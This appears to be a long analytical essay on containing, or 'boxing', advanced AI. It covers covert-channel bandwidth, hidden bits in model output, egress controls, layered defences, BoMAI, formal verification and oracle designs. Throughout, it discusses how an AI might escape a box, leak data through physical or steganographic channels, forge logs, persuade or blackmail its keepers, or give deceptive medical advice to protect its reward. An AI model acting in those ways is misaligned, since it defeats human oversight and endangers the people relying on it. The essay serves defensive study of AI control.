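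How safe a slow channel is depends on what the keepers want to contain. It is nearly as safe as no channel if they are worried about a terabyte of weights leaking, but it may be hardly safer than a fast one if they are worried about one persuasive paragraph or a signal telling an accomplice to go ahead.

### How slow is slow enough?

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which security engineers call the Orange Book, classes a covert channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second. In the section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the department explains that it chose this threshold because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem appropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it.

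At the other end, the guideline accepts channels of less than 1 bit per second in most settings, because they are often so deeply built into a system that removing them would cost too much. It also recommends that, wherever possible, systems be able to record the use of channels that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it. The channel in the worked example, at 0.14 bits per second, would be acceptable in most settings but fast enough to deserve a log. (The guideline writes "bandwidth" for what Shannon called capacity. Moskowitz and Kang complain about this, since B is only one of the things that determine C.)

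The requirements varied with how secure a system was supposed to be. According to Proctor and Neumann, a system in class B2 had to avoid storage channels faster than 1 bit per second but faced no restrictions on timing channels. Class B3 extended the rules to timing channels, and the top class, A1, required designers to use formal methods to search for channels. They knew of no standard that required a system to have no covert channels.

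These thresholds suited an office with many classified documents and a few possible spies. A channel running at just under 1 bit per second can still carry nearly 11,000 bytes a day, which is several pages of text. The guideline does not cover what a superintelligent system might accomplish with that much text, and the speed of a 1980s terminal is a poor basis for estimating it.

### Narrowing the channel

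Shannon's formula also shows how an engineer can reduce a leak. Shielding such as a Faraday cage reduces S for radio signals, although the computer's heat must still leave the cage. Adding noise increases N. Making a system respond more slowly, or only at fixed times, limits how often its behaviour can change, which has much the same effect as reducing B.

A fan blowing in the next room can mask a physical emission without slowing the computation, but adding noise to a channel that honest users also need interferes with their work. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a secure database in which an update goes through only if every user holding a copy agrees to it, so a spy can signal by refusing. The system can obscure the signal by adding random refusals. With thirteen other users who each refuse one time in ten, Moskowitz and Kang's formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, down from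 1 bit with no random refusals. But an ordinary update then takes nearly five attempts on average, even when there is no spy.

The same methods are now appearing in designs for AI systems. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, would send requests out in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes and, in sensitive settings, restrict answers to templates. These measures are meant to limit covert channels to a low rate that people can monitor, and the design document states that the channels cannot be eliminated completely.

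*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) argues for measuring containment in general by the number of bits that can cross a boundary in a given period. A boundary can look closed at one moment and still let information through over time. The total also grows when an agent can start other agents, because each may have its own channels. A limit of 1 bit per second per agent would still let ten thousand agents leak a total of 10,000 bits per second.

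Much more can leak once a computer has a legitimate connection to the outside. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway to sit on every cable leaving an AI data centre, so that inspectors could check compliance with a future international agreement. They were concerned with leaks by the company running the data centre, but their estimates would apply equally to an AI that had taken control of it. The gateway overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data and releases packets on a fixed schedule, much as Lampson wanted operating systems to do with covert channels. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues think stopping every bit is "likely futile".

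They estimate what would remain in a cluster of 200,000 processors. Someone could pass off deliberate interruptions as hardware failures, and encode about 1,000 bits a day in where the interruptions fall. Far more could hide in the text that the models produce. Inspectors can rerun a model to check its output, but small differences in arithmetic between runs force them to tolerate some deviation, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token (a token is a word or part of a word). At 2,000 tokens per processor per second, this comes to

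0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is running at full capacity and that the attacker controls all of its output. Cankaya and colleagues also expect the 0.1 bits to shrink as developers make the arithmetic exactly repeatable. Still, this hidden channel has nearly 300 million times the capacity of the one in the worked example, and like Lampson's bill, it runs through a legitimate channel.

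| Channel | Rate | Time for 1,500 bytes | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.14 bits per second | 23 hours | 1.8 million years |
| Upper limit of "acceptable" in 1985 | 1 bit per second | 3 hours 20 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Lower limit of "high" in 1985 | 100 bits per second | 2 minutes | 2,500 years |
| Hidden in a large cluster's text, worst case (Cankaya and colleagues) | 40 million bits per second | 0.3 milliseconds | 2.3 days |

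At least one AI developer has begun to use the size of its models as a defence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that anyone stealing them has to move an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that thieves would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network. The controls are mainly meant to stop human thieves, but they would equally obstruct a model that tried to copy itself out.

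Anthropic conceded at the time that its first version of the wider package of protections would almost certainly be imperfect. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (the RSP is the company's safety policy) objects that the weights also go to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. A limit on outgoing data would have to hold in all of them, since a thief needs only one copy.

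Limits of this kind do very little to stop messages from leaking. For a terabyte to take a month to leak, a developer would have to limit suspicious traffic to about 3 million bits per second. At that rate, the 250-word letter that took a day in the worked example would leak in four thousandths of a second.

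## Does a box have to be perfect?

Even if strict isolation is impossible, that does not by itself mean that boxing an AI fails. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses filter their air, and a standard high-efficiency filter lets through up to 3 in every 10,000 particles of the size it catches worst. The laboratories are still safer with the filters than without them.

An AI might look for gaps in its box, whereas a virus does not look for gaps in a filter. The physical argument therefore depends on P4, the premise that a capable AI could use the physical effects of its hardware. Some AIs could not use these effects, and others might use them to do great harm. The case for imperfect boxes is mostly about AIs between these extremes.

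### Cheap boxes and early warnings

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues complained that existing proposals for boxes seemed too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt. They argued that less burdensome ones could still reduce the risk, and graded containment by the burden it places on the developer. Light containment, such as an off switch within easy reach, is about as burdensome as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment, such as restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice questions, severely limits what anyone can do with it.

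*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) explains that light containment is for researchers who think they are years away from AGI. They will not accept severe handicaps to guard against it. Yet a project with narrower aims may unexpectedly produce the first AGI. Ordinary sandboxes and firewalls would probably not hold a superintelligence, but for such a team they only have to hold until somebody notices what the team has built.

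Babcock and colleagues agree with Vinge and other critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They want developers to box an AGI for testing while working on other ways to make it safe, for instance getting it to learn what people value and to accept correction. An AGI that did both would not need a box, but Babcock and colleagues think developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try.

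When a box is used for testing, accurate records matter as much as strong containment. The 2016 paper requires that an AGI have no direct control over its log files, and that a programmer who inspects its state see the computation it actually performed. A box that leaks a few bits could still be used for testing if it records everything the AI attempted. Forged logs would make even a perfectly sealed box unsuitable, because its keepers might rely on them when deciding whether to let the AI out.

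Sotala and Yampolskiy found a near-consensus in the literature they surveyed that external constraints might buy time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They saw value in boxing as a first line of defence, and suggested developing confinement software cheap enough that even a project with little interest in security would use it. They suggested this with some caution, because a team running elementary confinement might feel that it had done its duty.

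The harm from false security depends on what the team would have done without the box. A team that would otherwise have taken no precautions is better off with a weak box, but a careful team could be worse off if it trusts the box enough to run a system it would otherwise have left switched off.

Yampolskiy (2020) is much less willing to accept partial protection. In *On Controllability of AI*, he writes that where the potential impact is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control that system could also control easier ones.

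Although extinction is all or nothing, a precaution can still make it less likely. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% would be extremely valuable, even though nobody would call the result safe. Yampolskiy also accepts that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems, even if they get only one at the hardest, and boxes are best suited to the easier ones. His objection is stronger over the long run. If developers keep building more capable systems, they will eventually reach the hard case, and the extra time that boxes provided will have been useful only if somebody used it to find a better method.

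### Layers, and what they have in common

Engineers often build reliable systems out of unreliable parts by using several at once. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applies this idea to AI by copying the safety design of nuclear power stations. (The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's name for the moment when an apparently cooperative AI begins to act against its owners.) Turchin proposes four levels of defence:

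- an AI designed so that its failures do little damage
- limits on its abilities, with automatic shutdown at the first sign of a treacherous turn
- the box itself
- ways of stopping an AI that has already escaped.

Turchin expects little from the box alone, and guesses that it might have something like a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The hope is in the combination. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is

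0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Even very poor measures look good by this method. Turchin counts about 30 separate ideas for confinement and supposes that each fails nine times out of ten. The chance that they all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

These figures depend heavily on the layers being independent. Turchin points out that at Chernobyl the emergency rods, which operators insert to stop the chain reaction, briefly increased it because of their design. This helped cause the accident. The layers of an AI box could interact too. For example, a monitoring program that reads everything the AI writes gives the AI another program to attack.

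Boxes also face a problem that reactors do not, because the same intelligence attacks every layer. Turchin cites Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying small probabilities in such cases. An agent powerful enough to get past one stage may be powerful enough to get past them all, or may find a route that avoids them. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has some ability that defeats all four layers at once, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of escape is then

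0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

This is about a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. A fifth layer of the same kind would make almost no difference, but one that worked differently might help if it still held when the others had failed.

Babcock and colleagues recommend dissimilar mechanisms for this reason, with alarms between them. In their design, an AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken the inner ones, and each break should alert the developers, who can then switch the AI off. Alarms make failed attempts risky for the AI and stop it from keeping its progress and trying again the next day. They work only if people respond, and Babcock and colleagues warn that developers might disable an alarm that kept going off for no apparent reason.

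The number of times people use the AI also matters. If each use carries a probability p of escape, the chance of at least one escape in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, a thousand uses carry a risk of about 10%, and ten thousand uses about 63%. Turchin concludes that people should save a full AGI for a limited number of important questions and use narrower systems for everything else. That would be a drastic change from how companies sell AI now. A service answering a million questions a day would answer ten thousand in less than fifteen minutes.

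Turchin thinks many layers could contain an AI of about human level with fairly high probability, but might well not hold a superintelligence. He suggests stopping at a level where the AI is useful and still predictable, perhaps equivalent to ten people working together, though he admits the number is a guess. The main purpose of the box would then be to prevent the AI from improving itself into something the box could not hold.

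### An AI with no use for a leak

All these defences assume that the AI may want to get out. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead tried to design an AI that would gain nothing by escaping.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. If people give the reward for doing a task well, a good enough agent will learn to do the task. But a very capable agent might find that it could earn more by taking control of the reward, which would mean getting rid of anyone who could interfere. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" describes an agent called BoMAI (short for "boxed myopic AI") that is supposed to have no incentive to do this.

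BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Its work is divided into episodes, and it chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before opening the door, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps. Its output can therefore affect the outside world only after the episode's rewards are fixed, so a plan to seize power outside would not increase them.

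However, BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could get this wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider two theories it might form. One is that its reward is the number the operator types, and the other is that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting some process, once outside the room, that would later change the memory cell.

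They deal with this by making BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory. Each theory is a program that predicts observations and rewards. It has a limited working memory of ℓ cells while an episode is running, and unlimited memory between episodes. Before BoMAI has seen any evidence, the weight it gives to a theory is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells make a theory about a thousand times less probable. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can leave all the outside events to be worked out afterwards, when memory is free. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of them as they happen, which should take more cells.

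That last step is an assumption, called the Space Requirements Assumption. A theory is "benign" if, according to it, the rewards in an episode do not depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have influenced. The assumption is that any sufficiently accurate theory that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true theory does.

1. With enough experience, the theory BoMAI considers most probable becomes as accurate as anyone likes.
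2. By the assumption, if that theory is accurate but not benign, it uses more memory than the true one.
3. If β is small enough, BoMAI will almost certainly stop choosing theories that use more memory than the true one.
4. So from some episode onwards, its chosen theory is almost certainly benign.

The probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on benign theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0. A separate theorem shows that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less often.

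BoMAI is consistent with P1, P2 and P3. Its processor still gives off heat, and some of its emissions might still carry information. But it removes the motive that P4 takes for granted. A signal that leaves the room and has no effect on the reward before the door opens is useless to BoMAI. The dangerous leak is a round trip, in which a signal gets out, somebody acts on it, and the result changes the reward within the same episode. If such a trip were possible, the true theory of the world would not be benign, and the proof would fail. But preventing round trips within an hour or so is much easier than stopping every signal forever.

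The result has serious limits. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the design requires a room that blocks every known way for information to travel. In the online discussion of an early version, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter noted that a guarantee of safety "in the limit" depends on nothing irreversible going wrong before then. Cohen had only an informal argument that, well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans, it should learn that an open door means no more reward.

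The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked at ten simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and recorded the smallest neural network with an above-median score on each. The networks tended to be wider for problems with more variables, from 8 units for a problem with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24, though another problem with 24 variables needed only 400. They took this as a sign that the assumption can be tested, and said they had not settled whether it holds.

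Even a BoMAI that worked as intended would give answers that convinced the operator, whether or not they were correct. One commenter imagined asking it whether some symptoms needed emergency treatment. If the truth was yes, BoMAI would say no, because a worried operator would leave the room and its reward would stop. Cohen and colleagues also considered blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They didn't think this was extremely dangerous, since BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

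### Proofs about the box

Cohen's design calls for a formally verified operating system, meaning one with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for its roughly 10,000 lines of code, covering every possible case. The work took about twenty person-years, including time spent building tools.

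Later proofs showed that if an administrator divides a computer running seL4 into compartments with no permitted connection between them, a program in one compartment cannot change the data in another, or read it through any storage that the kernel manages. This holds for every program that could run there, however clever. For a boxed AI, that is a far stronger assurance than testing could give.

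The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as the mathematical model describes, that certain start-up code is correct, and that other devices in the machine cannot bypass the kernel and write to memory. They also leave out time, so one program could still signal to another by slowing it down, and the model does not include heat or radio waves.

Memory-corruption attacks like Lin and Qu's can make the assumption about memory false. seL4 also differs greatly from the systems that run AI. Large models run on graphics processors, often thousands of them connected together. Babcock and colleagues warned that the software controlling these processors is hard to check and an attractive target because it is very complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware.

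The physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to take the idea much further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only way to control an AI cleverer than its makers, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They propose that people should refuse to run powerful software, or to build the hardware for it, without a proof that it meets safety requirements. An AI could search for the proof, and a program short enough for people to check by hand could verify it, so nobody would need to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

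Formal verification has become more realistic because AI systems now produce long computer-checked proofs, which makes the kind of labour that went into seL4 less of an obstacle.

The usual reply, much like the one Cohen met about physics, is that a proof covers only a model of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that an AI cannot break a theorem, but it doesn't need to if one of the theorem's assumptions is false. Turchin adds that the proof may contain a mistake, and that testing is indispensable because even a system that works the first time can fail later. The first space shuttle launch succeeded, but the shuttle on the 25th was destroyed.

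The reply is correct, but a proof is still useful because it lets the designers of a box concentrate on a fairly short list of assumptions instead of worrying about every line of code as well as the physics. Engineers can give each compartment its own processor so that programs do not compete for one, or test memory for cells that disturb their neighbours, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

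### Halting and harming

The well-known paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible because of mathematical limits on what any computer can calculate. If it holds, this argument would be stronger than the physical one, because better engineering could never weaken it.

It rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

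Alfonseca and colleagues connect this with safety as follows. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, a procedure that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program T and input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions:

1. Run T on input I.
2. When it finishes, harm people.

HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only after T halts, so it harms people if T halts on I and harms nobody if T runs forever. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether T halts on I by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

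To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program that any computer can run, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute the answer to the "containment problem".

The proof is valid, but it uses "containment" in an unusual sense. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. They prove that no gatekeeper can both let every harmless program act and stop every harmful one. A box that stays shut doesn't have to tell the two kinds of program apart. Neither does a gatekeeper who refuses everything that isn't provably safe, though such a gatekeeper will turn away some harmless programs.

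The theorem also isn't evidence that a sealed machine leaks, because its proof depends on there being no leaks. For HaltHarm to be harmful only when T halts, running T must itself be harmless, and the paper's reason is that a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) "is isolated from the external world". The physical argument is that real computers are not isolated in this way. Someone can accept either the theorem or the physical argument without accepting the other.

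Undecidability also concerns procedures that must work for every program. Many particular programs are easy to judge, and engineers can write software so that they can prove things about it, as the seL4 team did. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that such methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be unrestricted and take the state of the world as its input. But to keep an AI in a box, engineers have to verify the box, which can be a small and restricted program even if the AI is neither.

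The paper's own example now shows that aNparticular case can be settled even when the general problem is undecidable. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting of any machine with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the five-state case was still open because mathematicians could not tell whether about 40 machines would ever halt. In 2024, an online collaboration settled it with a computer-checked proof.

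Alfonseca and colleagues are more moderate about practice than their title suggests. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, and that approximate methods can make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The theorem matters most for deciding when to release a boxed AI or which of its proposals to carry out, because no checker can make those decisions perfectly in every case.

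### Which walls are weakest

P4 is also a claim about AI's abilities, which have been changing quickly. AI systems in 2026 find many software flaws, and the strongest can often turn them into working attacks without help. This threatens the parts of a box that are made of software.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for the main products used to isolate programs. Every major one they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix every flaw easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. This worried them more than exotic escapes, such as turning ordinary components into radios, which they said "may seem unlikely".

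Skill at finding software flaws does not transfer easily to physical leaks. An AI looking for a software flaw gets quick, clear feedback, because an attack either works or doesn't. It can practise on an identical copy of the program, and it may have read the source code. With faint physical effects, it usually has none of these advantages. An AI could therefore be better than any human at breaking sandboxes and still not know how to get a message through a concrete wall.

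However, a breach of the software wall can also weaken the physical one. An AI that breaks out of its sandbox on a computer with no network connection is still in the room, but it may now have what it would need to use a physical channel: precise clocks, temperature readings and direct control over how hard the processor works. Removing such equipment from the machine is better than relying on software to forbid its use. Turchin borrows this principle from the chemical industry, where a 1978 article on plant safety was titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

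Defenders can use AI too. A developer can have its best model attack the box, fix the flaws it finds, and repeat until it finds no more. This should make boxes much more secure against existing models. But a developer most needs the box for a new model, which may be more capable than the one that tested it. If the new model finds flaws that the old one missed, the developer will learn of them only after putting the new model inside.

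### The argument that survives

P4 in its original form is too vague to show that boxing fails. It is probably false of an AI at about its keepers' level, on a shielded machine with no accomplice. For an AI far beyond them, nobody knows. A stronger version of the physical argument starts from that ignorance:

- A running computer has physical effects that its keepers cannot reduce to zero.
- Any assurance that these effects are harmless applies to a model of the box, and the model may leave some of them out.
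- An AI more capable than the people and tools that checked the box might find and use something they left out.
- The keepers cannot measure how likely this is without running such an AI, which is the thing they want to know is safe.
- Therefore nobody can show beforehand that a box will hold an AI of this kind, and nobody should make it the only safeguard.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on unknown physics or an AI that can do anything it likes, and it doesn't imply that escape is likely. Someone who shares Cohen's confidence that information can leave a room in only a few known ways could accept the whole argument and still put the chance of a purely physical escape at one in a million. But that estimate would be a judgement about physics and the designers' thoroughness, and no test of weaker systems could confirm it.

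Cohen's agent avoids the conclusion in one respect, because its safety depends partly on what it wants. Other developers could combine a box with their own reason to trust the AI inside. Someone who accepts the argument can keep boxing every system, but for the most capable ones they also need reason to expect that those systems would do no harm if they escaped.

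## Why a useful box needs an opening

An AI can do harm without escaping its box, because its keepers have to release its output in order to use it. A more secure box does not help with this. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box that releases only answers to questions, and note that the AI can still affect the world through those answers.

### Chalmers's dilemma

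Chalmers gave up on a leakproof simulated world in 2010 because running one is pointless if nothing in it affects anyone outside, and as soon as somebody watches, information comes out and may change what the watcher does.

Getting information from an AI becomes dangerous at Chalmers's next step, which is that the people watching can also let it out. Astronomers get information from stars without this risk. The people watching an AI would presumably keep some means of connecting it to the internet or to machinery, since many of the benefits depend on such connections. An AI that knew about these people could tell them about the diseases it would cure and the people who would die while they hesitated. Even without speaking to them, an AI that had read enough human writing might be able to work out how to behave so that anyone watching would decide to release it.

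Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world almost certainly would. The dilemma shows only that some information must come out, which is a weaker claim. How much harm that information can do depends on how much comes out and what people are willing to do in response. Chalmers also thought keepers could reasonably expect to watch earlier, weaker systems for a while without losing control of them.

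### A prisoner with time to think

In a 1993 thought experiment, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner could, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, the prisoner gets a year of thought every 32 seconds. If the jailer goes home for sixteen hours, the prisoner has about 1,800 years to think.

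Speed helps the prisoner less than these numbers suggest, because replies still arrive at the jailers' pace. If a jailer takes an hour to answer, the prisoner waits 114 subjective years for one more reply to learn from. Con artists adjust their story as the victim reacts, but a fast prisoner sees no more reactions than a slow one. Vinge also doubted that speed alone was enough, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The jailers can also reduce the prisoner's speed, as Chalmers suggested doing with a simulation whose inhabitants looked worrying.

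Vinge's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the jailers will follow the advice and won't notice what else it does. Suppose the advice is a design for a better battery. The jailers can test whether the battery works, but it is much harder to test whether the factory that makes it will also do something they didn't ask for. They would be far safer following only advice they fully understand, but then they would get few ideas that people could not have had themselves.

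So Vinge is probably right about jailers who want as much as possible from their prisoner, but it is much less clear that he is right about jailers willing to discard most of its advice. People can also be persuaded by someone who doesn't think much faster than they do. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, with a surprisingly high success rate.

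### Safe questions

Yampolskiy tried to make the opening too narrow for an AI to give advice through it. According to Babcock and colleagues, he sorted communication with an AI into levels by how much information is shared.

He also proposed asking only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI, given time. For example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, and a group of experts would check beforehand that the question was safe.

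If exactly one of the two cures works, a scientist who chooses at random needs three years half the time and six years the other half, or 4.5 years on average. An AI that knows the answer and gives it honestly reduces this to three years. If the AI lies, the scientist loses three years, which could also have happened through a wrong random choice.

Yampolskiy argued that such help speeds up progress without changing its outcome. That is plausible for one question. But over a thousand yes-or-no questions, the AI picks one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, which people guessing at random would almost certainly never have found. This matters if the questions affect one another, as successive decisions in one research programme would.

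The method also takes a lot of human work, because people have to think of every option themselves. The AI can't suggest a third cure, and after a few hundred good answers, the keepers will be tempted to ask it for one.

### One answer out of eight

Armstrong and O'Rourke analyse a more general design, the "low-bandwidth oracle". The keepers write a list of answers that they believe are harmless, and the AI picks one. In one example, the list contains companies and the AI has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are n companies and its choice comes in r-th place, its reward is

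(n − r) / (n − 1)

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

With eight companies, one answer carries at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

and a thousand such answers carry at most 3,000 bits. That is 375 bytes, or about 60 words of plain English.

The limit holds only if the keepers learn nothing except the choice. If the AI can also decide in which of the next sixty seconds to answer, the timing can carry another log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, almost twice as much as the answer itself. The keepers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

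A dangerous message could fit in sixty words, but someone would have to translate a thousand company names into those words, and the keepers have no reason to try. The risk is greater when the keepers combine the pieces themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. The two oracles could work together to make the combined answer dangerous even though each half is harmless. The keepers can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, but only if half an answer can be checked. A single oracle could also spread a dangerous message over several answers, so it must care only about the reward for its next answer.

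Restricting an AI's output to a few bits limits how many alternatives it can choose among, but not how much depends on the choice. Whether to launch a missile is one bit, and so is whether a new AI is safe to connect to the internet. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a yes or no is very unlikely to get an oracle released, which seems right unless somebody asks it something like whether an AI is safe to connect. They warn particularly against questions where the AI can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. A share tip, for example, can come true because investors follow it.

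*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that people might become dependent on an oracle. That could happen even if its answers were very short, as long as they were usually right.

### Longer answers without the motive

In a second design, the "counterfactual oracle", Armstrong and O'Rourke allow answers of any length but try to remove the oracle's reason for manipulating whoever reads them.

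1. The AI writes down a prediction, such as a company's profit.
2. Usually, the keepers switch it off with no reward and then read the prediction.
3. Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads the prediction. An automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the AI according to how close it came.

The AI can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by writing something that would influence a reader. It does not know beforehand whether anyone will see an answer, so it has to predict accurately every time.

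The prediction describes a world in which nobody has read it, and the real world can differ. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. So if a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, people seeing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the published ones.

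The design also limits what people can ask. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be ready to test it whenever the answer stays hidden, because otherwise the automatic system can't score the answer. Like Cohen's boxed agent, the oracle is safe only if its sole goal is the reward and nobody can tamper with the scoring.

### What goes in

Strict isolation restricts information going in as well as out, and incoming information can help an AI misuse whatever opening it has. Babcock and colleagues list material that keepers might want to withhold: personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, books on computer security, and manuals for the AI's own hardware and software. A more intelligent system could learn some of this from novels or physics textbooks. Nobody knows how little information would be enough. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's speculation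 that a superintelligence could learn how the world works from very little data, and the opposing view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that this takes a great deal of gradual observation.

Keepers have one advantage over ordinary security engineers, who cannot rely on an attacker's ignorance. If keepers control everything the AI learns from, they can choose what to withhold from it. They could also wipe its memory of the researchers between runs, or let it interact only with a virtual world that contains few clues about the real one.

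Chalmers described a virtual world in which one process simulates the physics and a separate one runs the minds. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brain and would probably become dualists. Bennett attributes the same mistake to AI researchers. In the inhabitants, it would help their keepers, because an AI that doesn't know it runs on a chip has no reason to think about the chip's radio emissions.

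But keeping an AI ignorant makes it much less useful. An AI cannot draft a contract without knowing something about people, or improve a program without knowing about computers. Babcock and colleagues point out that ignorance also conflicts with teaching an AI human values, since information about what people want is useful for manipulating them. Developers of today's language models have mostly given up this protection by training them on a large share of published writing, including hardware manuals and texts on psychology.

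### What a narrow opening costs

The table compares four openings, assuming that a 500-word text takes up about 3,000 bytes.

| Opening | Most that one use can carry | What people get | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | A choice between two plans they already have | Any new plan |
| One answer out of eight | 3 bits | A forecast or a pick from their own list | Explanations, and anything not on the list |
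| A 500-word text | About 24,000 bits | New ideas, with reasons | Most of their protection against persuasion |
| An agent with tools | No fixed limit | Finished work | A person's decision before each effect |

Restricting a boxed AI to multiple-choice answers would make it very slow at delivering code. Two hundred lines of code, at 40 characters a line, come to 64,000 bits. Getting them out through questions with eight possible answers would take more than 21,000 questions, or about 44 eight-hour working days at one question a minute. Compressing the code would shorten this several times over, but hiring a programmer would still be quicker.

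Babcock and colleagues expected responsible researchers to accept precautions that kept costs within the same order of magnitude. They also worried that a container might be usable only up to a point, and that a researcher who reached that point would break something essential to get around the restriction.

Commercial developers have instead connected their systems to the outside world. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. These connections make the products useful, because a version that could only answer questions would leave the customer to do the work.

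Access of this kind was already common in 2025. That summer, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people about AI agents, which it defined as systems that can act in the real world and carry out several steps of a task. 23% said their organisations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs had begun experimenting. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers for its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Each server gives a model access to an outside tool or data source.

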